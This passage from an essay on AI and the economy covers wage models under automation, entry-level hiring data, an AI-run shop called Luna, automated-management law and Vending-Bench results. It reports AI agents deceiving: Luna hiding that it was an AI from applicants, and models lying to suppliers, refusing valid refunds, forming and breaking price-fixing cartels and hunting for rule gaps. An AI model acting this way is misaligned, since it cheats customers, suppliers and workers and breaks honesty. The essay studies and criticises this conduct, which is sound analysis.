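| Machine | 100 units | 50 units | 2 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 5 units | 0.2 units |

Suppose a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at research but only ten times as productive at support. A firm has ten machine-hours and needs 50 units of support. Without people, it spends one machine-hour on support and produces 900 units of research in the other nine. If ten people each do an hour of support, the machine can spend all ten hours on research and produce 1,000 units. If those people did research instead, they would add only ten units. The firm should therefore hire them for support.

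Comparative advantage would leave people useful work, but that work would not pay much. A machine can do in six minutes the support work that takes a person an hour, so the firm will never pay more for that hour than a tenth of the price of a machine-hour. That limit is $10 if a machine-hour costs $100, and 50 cents if it costs $5. The premises don't ensure that either amount covers food and rent. Barnett (2025) makes this objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, arguing that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food.

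Even the work is less certain than the example suggests, because an agent would have to give the person the customer's history and check the replies. If this took more than six minutes of machine time for each human hour, the firm would do better without the person. Involving a person can also be inefficient within longer processes. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several adjacent steps as one chain. They show that assigning steps by comparative advantage can then be a mistake, because giving a person a middle step they are relatively good at breaks the chain. This is a serious problem for human work in an autonomous online organisation, where agents already handle the steps before and after.

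Better machines can also change which task suits the person. If machines improved only at support, from 50 units an hour to more than 500, support would no longer be the person's relative strength. The person would switch to research, where an hour's pay could not exceed a hundredth of the price of a machine-hour.

### If machine time becomes abundant

Cheaper machine time lowers the dollar limit on pay. If the price of a machine-hour fell from $100 to $1, the most a person could earn for an hour's support would fall from $10 to 10 cents. Whether this made them poorer would depend on what they wanted to buy. An hour's pay at the limit would still buy a tenth of a machine-hour, or ten units of research. The price of anything machines produced using only their own time would have fallen as fast as the limit on pay. Rent would probably not have fallen as fast, because machines can't make more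 land and may need some of it for data centres.

The argument would fail if machine time became so plentiful that some of it stood idle. A machine could then do the support without giving up any research, and the person would save the firm only a little electricity. The case for human work therefore depends on machine time staying scarce, which it will as long as people can find valuable new uses for it or, in the example, as long as somebody will pay for more research.

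### Restrepo's limit on wages

Restrepo builds similar reasoning into a model of the whole economy. He assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of *compute* (computing resources). This includes physical work, because computers can control machinery. He also assumes that compute grows without limit, that competition makes people's pay equal to what their work adds to output, and that doubling both labour and compute would double output.

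The model divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Restrepo's suggested examples are energy production, logistics, decision-making and science. *Supplementary* work, which Restrepo called "accessory" work in a July 2025 draft, is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design and customer support, the job that went to people in the example above.

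Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If people alone did any of it, the amount would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and growth would stall. People may still do some bottleneck work alongside the machines, and some supplementary work may remain theirs alone. In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills, output is:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *C* × *H*)

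A worker earns *A* × *C*, where *A* is the output from each unit of compute and *C* is the compute that a worker saves at the task where they save most. This is the value of the compute needed to replace them, the tenth of a machine-hour described earlier. It doesn't rise as total compute grows, so wages stop growing with the economy. People in supplementary jobs that machines don't do earn even less than their replacement cost, because machines would take over those jobs if they earned more.

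Labour's share of income is *C* × *H* divided by (*Q* + *C* × *H*), which approaches zero as compute (*Q*) grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers combined perform about 10^21. On those estimates, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. If replacing a worker took as many operations as a brain performs, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold before labour's share fell to a half. That would take about 16 years if compute doubled every year. Labour's share would fall sooner if AI could do the same jobs with fewer operations.

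Pay does not have to fall when workers' share of income does. Restrepo imagines moving a small, representative part of the workforce into a zone without AI, where they would work as people did before it existed and produce as much per head. In an efficient economy, this move could not increase total output, so these people must already have been earning at least that much outside the zone. Total wages after AGI are therefore at least as high as before it, though some workers could still lose a great deal.

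The proof also compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues point out that this comparison is little guide to the move from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also question whether people and compute are the only things that limit output, since the economy needs minerals that neither can readily produce.

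Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if other resources are scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. Barnett is more pessimistic. If AI systems can replace workers completely, adding more of them is like adding workers, which lowers output per worker when land is fixed. In a standard model where land accounts for a tenth of output, multiplying workers and equipment by a thousand roughly halves the wage. Doubling productivity would cancel that loss, so wages could rise for many years while technology improves. Barnett argues that technology must eventually reach physical limits. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

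In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people who could not afford food died and labour became scarce again. Barnett notes that AI workers would remove this limit, since they need only energy. In January 2025 he put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses rather than outputs of a model. They cover only wages, and people could also live on dividends, state benefits or charity.

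Slower growth in compute would delay all of this. According to Thompson and colleagues, the performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms can make up for slower improvement in chips, however. Algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, according to an estimate in the same comment.

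### When hard tasks hold back the rest

Restrepo's result depends on machines being able to do every bottleneck task. Jones and Tonetti ask what happens if some tasks remain beyond machines for a long time, or forever. They model the economy as a chain with weak links, in which every task is essential and a huge amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that cognitive work a person could do remotely with a computer earns about a third of national income. They calculate that if machines suddenly did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18%, because the other tasks would limit production. This figure depends heavily on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can compensate for less of another and is zero when tasks cannot compensate for each other at all. Jones and Tonetti use an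 elasticity of 0.3, but with 0.75, output would more than triple.

The long-run effect on pay depends on what happens to the last human tasks.

| Tasks that only people can do | Labour's share of income in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| A small fraction remains for ever | Approaches 100% | Falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year |
| The fraction shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 63% | High or explosive, depending on how fast machines improve |
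| None remain after some date | Falls to zero | Explosive |

In the first row, labour takes almost all the income, the opposite of Restrepo's conclusion. Machines have become so productive at everything else that their output is nearly free, so the income goes to what is still scarce, which is labour. The two models give the same result for the last row, where people have no essential task left to themselves, but they differ on whether machines will ever reach that point. Wages depend on a similar question in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Korinek and Suh show that wages may rise for ever if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, but collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it.

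People could become worse off long before the last human task disappears. In the benchmark case of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income collapses if the tasks that need people disappear faster than better tools and a more productive economy raise earnings from the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's model also assumes that workers are interchangeable, so when machines take over one task, everyone can move to the remaining tasks and share the high pay. In practice, a translator cannot quickly become an electrician, so people who already had the scarce skill would benefit first. Many others could do badly even if human labour as a whole did well.

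The forecasts vary widely. If automation continues at its historical pace, average income in 2060 will be only 13% higher than under steady growth. If the whole economy starts to improve as quickly as the computer industry has, growth will reach almost 10% a year by 2040, and income will theoretically become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even this growth is too slow and forecasts at least 30% by 2040, because automation will arrive earlier.

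The historical measurements behind these forecasts are also sensitive to assumptions. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. They estimate that in private business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT estimated. Their general point, that one hard-to-automate task can limit the gains from automating many easy ones, is more convincing than any of the dates.

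### Linked tasks within a job

The same idea applies to a single job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider work in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and can do them better.

Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the job's value is the four qualities multiplied together. With two hours on each task, the job is worth 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If machines take over two tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others, and the job is worth 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. Partial automation can therefore raise a worker's pay. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are linked in this way, measures that only count the tasks AI can do will overstate job losses.

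The same arithmetic shows how suddenly the benefit can end. In this example, machines do three of the tasks and the worker spends all eight hours on the fourth. The table shows how much the worker adds compared with having a machine do the fourth task too, ignoring wages and the cost of the machines.

| Quality of the machines | Value with the worker | Value without the worker | What the worker adds |
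|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 81 | 135 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,744 | 2,401 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

As the machines improve, the worker becomes more valuable to the firm for a long time, then quite quickly becomes worthless to it. The example assumes that work gets better in proportion to the time someone spends on it, which is true of few tasks. Eight hours on a routine email would not make it eight times as good as one hour would. If extra time helped less, the worker would lose their value to the firm sooner.

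Firms also have an incentive to automate a job's last task. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million on automating one task. One firm would still need its worker for 19 other tasks, while the other would be automating its worker's last task and would save the whole salary. Jobs with only a few tasks are therefore at more risk than their current use of AI suggests. Restrepo's model has a similar drop in wages when the pace of automation depends on progress in AI rather than on a shortage of compute. In that case, people with a skill that machines lack earn a premium until machines can do the last task that needs it.

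Higher productivity doesn't guarantee that a firm will keep all its workers. If ten people each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten each, the firm needs only one of them unless customers buy more calculators. Cheaper legal advice might attract many new clients, but cheaper funeral programmes would not lead to more funerals.

A fully autonomous organisation has no employees who could gain from having more time for the tasks left after automation, but it can still affect pay at other firms. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans notes that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker may be contributing more while the firm finds it easier to do without them. A competitor that runs well with no staff would make full automation credible, even to a firm that had no plans to copy it.

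## How jobs are changing, and what working for an AI manager is like

Companies that run without staff are still too rare to show up in employment statistics, and official registers don't record whether people or agents do a company's work, so the available evidence is indirect. More people are founding companies with few or no employees, and some established employers are hiring fewer juniors. AI is a plausible cause of both trends, but there are other plausible causes.

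### Companies with few or no employees

According to a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times in 2026, average weekly applications to form new businesses in the US never reached 80,000 in the 15 years to 2019. They have almost always been above 100,000 since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The article also reports that the number of new application software companies in the UK rose by 40% to 28,100 in the first half of the year, more than in any other sector.

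The American comparison leaves out the years from 2020 to 2022, when most of the rise happened. The US Census Bureau counted about 5.4 million business applications in 2021, or roughly 104,000 a week, the year before ChatGPT was released. Language models may have helped keep the number high, but they can't have caused the original jump. An application is also only a request for a tax number, and many applicants never hire anyone or sell anything.

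The British figure is better evidence, because the rise is recent and is in software, where AI tools help founders most. But it also counts registrations, and registering a company is cheap. The figure doesn't show how many of the 28,100 companies have customers or staff, or how many would have existed anyway. If AI lets people build an app in a weekend, some of the extra companies may close soon after they are registered.

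One London founder works with a single partner, and each of them has five screens on which agents constantly carry out complex tasks. He finds the pace exhausting because the agents also work overnight, and someone has to check what they produce and give them more to do. Ziv Reichert, a venture capitalist, also says he has more decisions to make and has "never been busier".

Suppose it takes ten minutes to check an hour of an agent's work. A founder with six agents can just keep up during the day, but if the agents also run for eight hours overnight, their work will take another eight hours to check. The founder must then check less carefully, run fewer agents or hire someone.

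Vincent Huguet, a co-founder of the freelance marketplace Malt, expects many of these companies to hire people eventually. He argues that AI-made products and marketing are often mediocre and alike, so a company needs good people to stand out. Huguet's business depends on companies hiring people, but the poor sales of Andon Labs' fifteen businesses give his argument some support.

### Jobs that employers never created

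The largest recent estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Their report, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), says the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the number had kept growing along its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The remaining 800,000 or so are jobs that employers would have added if the earlier trend had continued.

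This estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. The whole gap would disappear if factors other than AI had slowed white-collar employment growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019. The report gives two such factors, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Both fit the initial timing quite well, since in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could not do much office work unsupervised. AI is a more convincing explanation for why employment has not recovered since.

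The researchers also say that the missing workers were mostly never hired, rather than laid off. This would explain why so few people report losing a job to AI. A graduate who gets no reply because a firm has cancelled its junior posts has not lost a job, and probably doesn't know the reason. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI.

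### Entry-level hiring

The best evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records on between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in the July 2025 data. Older workers had no comparable gap.

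The fall came mainly from less hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to replace tasks than to support their own work. It remained when the economists excluded technology firms and allowed for exposure to higher interest rates, but it shrank when they accounted for education. It was also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present it as an early warning and don't claim that AI caused it. They find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

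Their sample can't show whether new companies are making up for the lost jobs, because it includes only firms that existed throughout the period from January 2021, few of which have under ten employees. For example, it leaves out graduates who started a company in 2024 or joined one founded that year.

Other evidence is mixed. According to IO+'s *AI’s real labor impact* (2026), Anthropic found that young people's rate of finding jobs in occupations exposed to AI had dropped by about 14% compared with unexposed ones. But North Dallas Gazette's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) reports that a University of Maryland project analysed 155 million job advertisements and found that entry-level posts made up 6% of advertisements in 2025, the highest share in eight years apart from the post-pandemic boom. Semafor's *Debatable* cites a study by the company Ramp in which firms that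 adopted AI grew their workforce by 10.2% over two years, and their entry-level staff by even more.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Maryland figure covers the whole economy, so jobs in shops and hospitals can hide a fall in office jobs. It also counts advertisements rather than hires, and AI makes advertisements easier to write. Ramp's result may reflect which firms adopt AI, since companies that were already growing have more money for new tools and more reason to recruit. The payroll data deserve more weight because they measure employment directly and separate out the occupations exposed to AI.

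AI is probably worsening an existing decline in entry-level jobs. In the UK, FE News' *Milburn’s first rung must teach something on purpose* notes that the decline began before ChatGPT. Apprenticeship starts among people aged 16 to 24 have fallen by about 40% in a decade, and the minimum wage for 18- to 20-year-olds has risen by 65% in five years, which makes beginners more expensive to employ.

### Where future supervisors would come from

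Junior posts also train the people who later supervise others. In a June report described in IBTimes UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs*, the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm PwC warn that companies may run short of experienced managers. Beginners learned to judge documents and data analysis by doing such work themselves. If agents do it instead, fewer people will get that practice, but companies will still need people who can recognise when the agents' work is bad.

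If a profession hired fewer juniors, the resulting shortage of supervisors would appear years later. Suppose a profession hires 2,000 juniors a year and one in five becomes a supervisor after ten years, which makes 400 new supervisors a year. If it cuts junior hiring by 19%, it will still get 400 a year for the next decade, from people it has already hired. Then the number will drop to about 324, and training replacements in the same way will take another ten years.

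Each employer also has a reason to leave the training to others. In the FE News article, the writer recalls his first boss telling him that he would be useless for two years, and thinks the boss was right. A firm that pays for those two years may then lose the employee to a competitor. Beginners' routine work used to cover some of the cost of training them, but agents now do that work for less. Employers are already asking for more from beginners. *AI upends entry level job market demanding senior skills from day* reports PwC's finding that AI-exposed entry-level roles requiring skills such as leadership and judgement grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while comparable roles that had not adapted shrank by 10%.

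A shortage of supervisors is not inevitable, because junior work was often a poor way of learning. The FE News article argues that beginners mostly picked things up from whoever sat nearby, and that employers could teach the same skills deliberately. Running a small business with agents might also teach people to check work, because checking would be most of their job, though they would learn more slowly without an experienced colleague to point out what they had missed. If agents become reliable managers, companies may also need fewer supervisors.

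### Luna's shop

Agents that manage people are much rarer than agents that do office tasks. The best-documented case is Luna, which has managed Andon Market in San Francisco since the shop opened on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs told it to make a profit from its $100,000 budget. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

According to News Anyway, Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews of five to 15 minutes with its camera off. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that it offered some applicants work after a single call and did not always say that it was an AI. Luna said that disclosing this in the advertisement would confuse candidates and put off good ones. It admitted being an AI when an applicant remarked that they couldn't see its face.

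NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that the shop lost $13,000 in its first month and closed for three days because Luna had not scheduled anyone to work. Luna also set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired, according to Success. Experience might explain the difference among so few employees, but a human employer would have to justify it too.

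Later reports disagree about the losses. Entrepreneur reported a loss of $62,000. About a month later, a reporter quoted by Slashdot visited the shop and saw about $60,000 still in the account, which would mean a loss of about $40,000. One of the reports may have confused the money left with the money lost.

### The dismissal

Luna wrote an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna kept forgiving the employee because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory.

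*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other incidents. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed but then withdrew permission. The employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee was about to leave the shop unattended and Luna told them to stop. The Next Web reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no action under the worker's contract.

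Eventually people at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory thoroughly for the guidelines and then consider whether the employee was really the right fit. Luna found the policy and recommended "parting ways". People at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. According to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), Luna thought a conversation with a person would be the best way to do it.

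Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. That description is generous, because although Luna wrote the rule and made the recommendation, people decided when to raise the matter, approved the outcome and told the worker. Asking whether somebody is "really the right fit" after 17 late arrivals also suggests the answer. Andon Labs later replayed the case with seven leading models and found that the most advanced ones agreed with Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. The replay shows what models recommend when they are given the facts, but Luna had struggled to bring the facts together without help.

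Luna was hastier in looking for a replacement. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first scheduled interview and may have lacked the right experience.

Andon Labs was the workers' legal employer throughout. It guaranteed their pay and legal protections, so their livelihoods did not depend on Luna, their AI manager. The company said it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. A separate system compared Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerted the company when Luna broke them.

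### What the workers thought

The employees complained mostly about Luna's incompetence. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". According to Entrepreneur, Kaia Rivera, who opened the shop in the mornings, described Luna as probably her most lenient boss but said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. It also messaged staff late at night and posted one employee's salary in a channel the others could read.

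Felix Carson, a clerk who worked for an AI manager called Luna, said it was almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored an instruction to check something in the back because doing so would have left the sales floor empty. Luna also kept asking him to pick up a loose coaster that was really an electrical cover built into the floor. Even so, he thought Luna was a decent manager.

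Luna's authority caused the most trouble when Luna was unavailable. In June, two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

Luna could be lenient because Andon Labs was paying for the losses, so its behaviour does not show that AI managers are naturally kind. A business with a month's money left might give its agent much stricter instructions, and the agent could watch every worker all day at little extra cost. Luna once tightened the handbook after security footage showed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, has said the experiment did not show an AI being more ruthless than a person, but he warns that companies are increasingly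 training models to pursue goals ruthlessly.

### What carries over to online organisations

Some of the shop's difficulties come from having physical premises. An online business has no door to unlock and no electrical cover for its agent to mistake for a coaster. But Luna gave its staff instructions through the messaging service Slack, as an agent would with remote workers, so the rest of the working relationship would be similar online.

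The lost handbook matters even for an organisation without employees. Luna found the policy when told to look, so the text had survived but the agent had stopped consulting it. An agent running an online business could lose track of rules about refunds, suppliers and advertising in the same way. It may also have to handle far more at once. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an Andon Labs agent that took simultaneous orders from about 25 journalists. The agent recorded some items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the deadline.

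Luna's employees noticed many of its mistakes and worked around them, so the shop probably makes an agent look more capable than it would be alone. A fully autonomous organisation has no one like Carson to ignore a bad instruction. Its customers might notice some errors, but they have less reason to help and can buy elsewhere.

Remote freelancers would also lack the protection that Andon Labs gave its staff. An agent could forget a payment it had promised them, and they might not know how to contact a person about it.

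### Agents that hire people for single tasks

An AI agent can hire people to do physical work. Luna, for example, found painters through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them afterwards, according to blooloop. It also hired a contractor to build furniture and put up shelves. The tradespeople did ordinary jobs for ordinary pay.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is designed for AI agents to hire people for such errands. People list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search the listings through a software connection and book someone, or post a paid task for people to apply for. Typical suggested tasks include collecting a parcel, photographing a building or attending a meeting.

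The number of people listed on such a site is a poor measure of how much work it offers. Listing yourself is free, so a site could have a hundred thousand profiles without a single paid errand. The number of completed, paid tasks is a better measure, though it doesn't show whether an agent decided it needed help or its owner told it to place the order. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, offered his services on RentAHuman soon after it opened and earned nothing. Most of the tasks he found were publicity for AI start-ups. One reporter's experience in the site's first weeks doesn't show how much work it offers now, but it is a good reason to ignore the sign-up figures.

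If demand does grow, the people doing the errands will be in a weak position. They may not know who the owner is or what a task is for. An agent could also split a job among several people so that none of them sees anything suspicious. A courier who collects one parcel, for example, is unlikely to notice that the operation is a fraud.

### Laws on automated management

Gilman (2025) reported in *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire* that human managers were already using AI for major personnel decisions. Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a person to make or review the most serious of these decisions.

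The EU's Platform Work Directive goes furthest. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers *digital labour platforms*, which use automated systems to organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, as delivery and ride-hailing apps do. A human must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The platform must also have enough people with the competence and authority to oversee its automated systems and overrule them. Workers can ask a contact person to explain a decision and can have it reviewed.

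California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, in 2025. It would have banned employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and required those relying mainly on one to have a person review its output along with other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its notice requirements were so broad that they would cover even harmless tools. Separate state privacy regulations cover some of the same decisions from January 2027.

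| Rule | What it requires of people | Whether it would reach a small online organisation |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Take decisions to suspend or dismiss; oversee systems; explain and review decisions | If it organises individuals' paid work for customers |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Intervene on request in important decisions that a system is allowed to make alone | Usually, if it manages people in the EU |
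| California's SB 7 (vetoed) | Review dismissals based mainly on a system's output | It would have, if it had workers in California |
| California's privacy regulations | Hear appeals, if the employer offers them instead of an opt-out | Usually not, because they exempt most small businesses |

Andon Market is a shop, so the EU directive would not cover it even in Europe. The directive might cover an online translation business whose agent assigned each customer's order to a freelancer. If so, the agent could still choose the translator and check the text, but it could not lawfully end the translator's contract. RentAHuman is harder to classify, because the directive excludes websites that only display offers and leave the parties to arrange the work.

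The duties depend on somebody at the organisation having the time and knowledge to use their authority. An owner who approves every dismissal in five seconds may satisfy the wording without really protecting the worker. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. A court could treat an agent's recommendation to dismiss someone the same way.

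An organisation with no human workers avoids nearly all of these duties because it has nobody to dismiss. Once it starts managing freelancers, the rules may require it to involve a person with authority over the agent. That makes hiring people more expensive for organisations that have automated everything else, and gives them another reason to keep using agents.

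## Choosing the goals and checking the results

An organisation that never hires anyone still needs a purpose, and people often say that deciding what is worth doing will remain a human job. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An organisation should serve someone's interests.
2. No instruction covers every case that will come up.
3. So someone whose interests count must keep interpreting the instruction and revising it.

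Few people would dispute the first premise, but it leaves open whose interests count. It is also a claim about what should happen, so the conclusion is too. The argument can show that it would be a mistake for people to stop setting goals for their organisations, but not that they couldn't stop. The second premise is easier to test, by giving an agent a very short instruction and seeing what it does in cases the instruction doesn't cover.

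### What a bare profit goal leaves out

Andon Labs has in effect been running this test with Vending-Bench 2, its simulated market. It gives each model $500 and a vending machine, and tells the model it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. Withholding a dollar from a customer who is owed a refund therefore raises the score as much as earning a dollar by selling a drink. In a multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

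Futurism reports that in early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished the solo game with just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to the fan site Claude World, it got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought only from them, when it had also been ordering from other suppliers. In its review of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successes. In the Arena, it recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

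A July 2026 game shows how the profit goal leads to this. According to the Russian news site Inc. Russia, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost them $1.50. Once they had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the lower price, and Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify it. Suppose three machines share 30 sales a day equally. At $2.15, each makes 10 × $0.65 = $6.50. A machine that charges $2.14 and takes every sale makes 30 × $0.64 = $19.20, at least until the others notice. An agent whose only goal is profit therefore has a reason to propose the cartel and then a reason to break it.

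Later models behaved differently, but they didn't improve steadily.

| Model, and when Andon Labs reported on it in 2026 | Price-fixing in the Arena | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Took part, but less often than earlier Claude models | No other deception found |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Started every cartel in five games | Lied to a supplier about a rival's quote |
| GPT-5.5, June | Never joined | Quoted real prices to suppliers |
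| Claude Opus 5, July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Lied to suppliers, ignored valid refund requests |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Considered it about thirty times and always refused | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | None | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a lie in which Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old supplier's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

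These results support the second premise. Opus 5.5 had stopped colluding but still cheated suppliers and customers, so closing one gap in the rules left others open. Opus 4.8 even looked for one. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it considered whether another agent could report it for collusion, concluded that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

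The results also come from a small number of games, and the models often knew they were in a simulation. They may behave more honestly in real work, as a person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. The problem also occurs outside simulations, since the agent that invoiced strangers for work it had not done in Bottleneck Labs' trial was dealing with real people.

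### Judgement and prediction

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish two parts of a decision. *Prediction* is using the information you have to fill in what you don't know, such as whether a customer's complaint is genuine. *Judgement* is working out how much each possible outcome matters. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), Agrawal and his colleagues divide judgement further into noticing where something could be improved and knowing which action is best in each situation.

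Suppose a customer asks for a $60 refund and the agent predicts a 30% chance that the complaint is genuine. Paying a false claim wastes $60. Refusing a genuine one wrongs an honest customer, and the owner has to decide how bad that is. If it is as bad as losing *W* dollars, the agent should pay when 0.3 × *W* is more than 0.7 × $60, or when *W* is above $140. Two owners who accept the same 30% estimate can therefore disagree about the refund. An owner who puts *W* at $200 would pay, while one who counts only $20 of lost future sales would refuse.

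However, an agent might learn *W* by watching the owner's decisions. If the owner pays refunds at a 30% chance but refuses them at 20%, then *W* must be between $140 and $240. The owner may never have thought of a number and might give a wrong one if asked. The agent can then predict the owner's judgement, and may come to know the owner's preferences better than the owner can state them. Catalini and his co-authors expect agents to take over both kinds of judgement as they learn from more experience, but Agrawal and his colleagues conclude that flexible human judgement becomes more valuable as the tools improve.

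This is a good objection to the idea that a person must do all the interpreting. It works best for decisions that come up often. An agent can learn a lot from a hundred refund decisions about how to handle the next refund, but very little about whether the owner would want to join a cartel. The owner may also have refused some refunds in haste during a busy week, and the agent could mistake those refusals for a preference. People also change their minds when they see the results of their instructions.

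An agent can also know what people want and not act on it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered proposing it to a rival as "market stabilization". And if the owner is greedy, an agent that understands the owner perfectly will be greedy too, so that understanding does not protect customers.

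A weaker form of the argument therefore still holds. Agents could do most of the everyday interpreting, while people kept the power to correct them and change the goal. Using that power might take the owner of a small business an hour or two a month, so it would not create many jobs.

### Competition and indifferent owners

Owners would keep the right to choose an organisation's goals, but competition could force them to put profit first. If a rival never pays refunds, an honest business has higher costs and may have to copy the rival or close.

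Andon Labs' games give this objection less support than one might expect. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five Arena games and still finished behind GPT-5.5, which never joined one. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, has the highest average in the solo game, at $15,515. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 ($9,235 against $11,182), but this was also in the solo game, where there are no rivals to collude with, so giving up cartels can't explain the difference.

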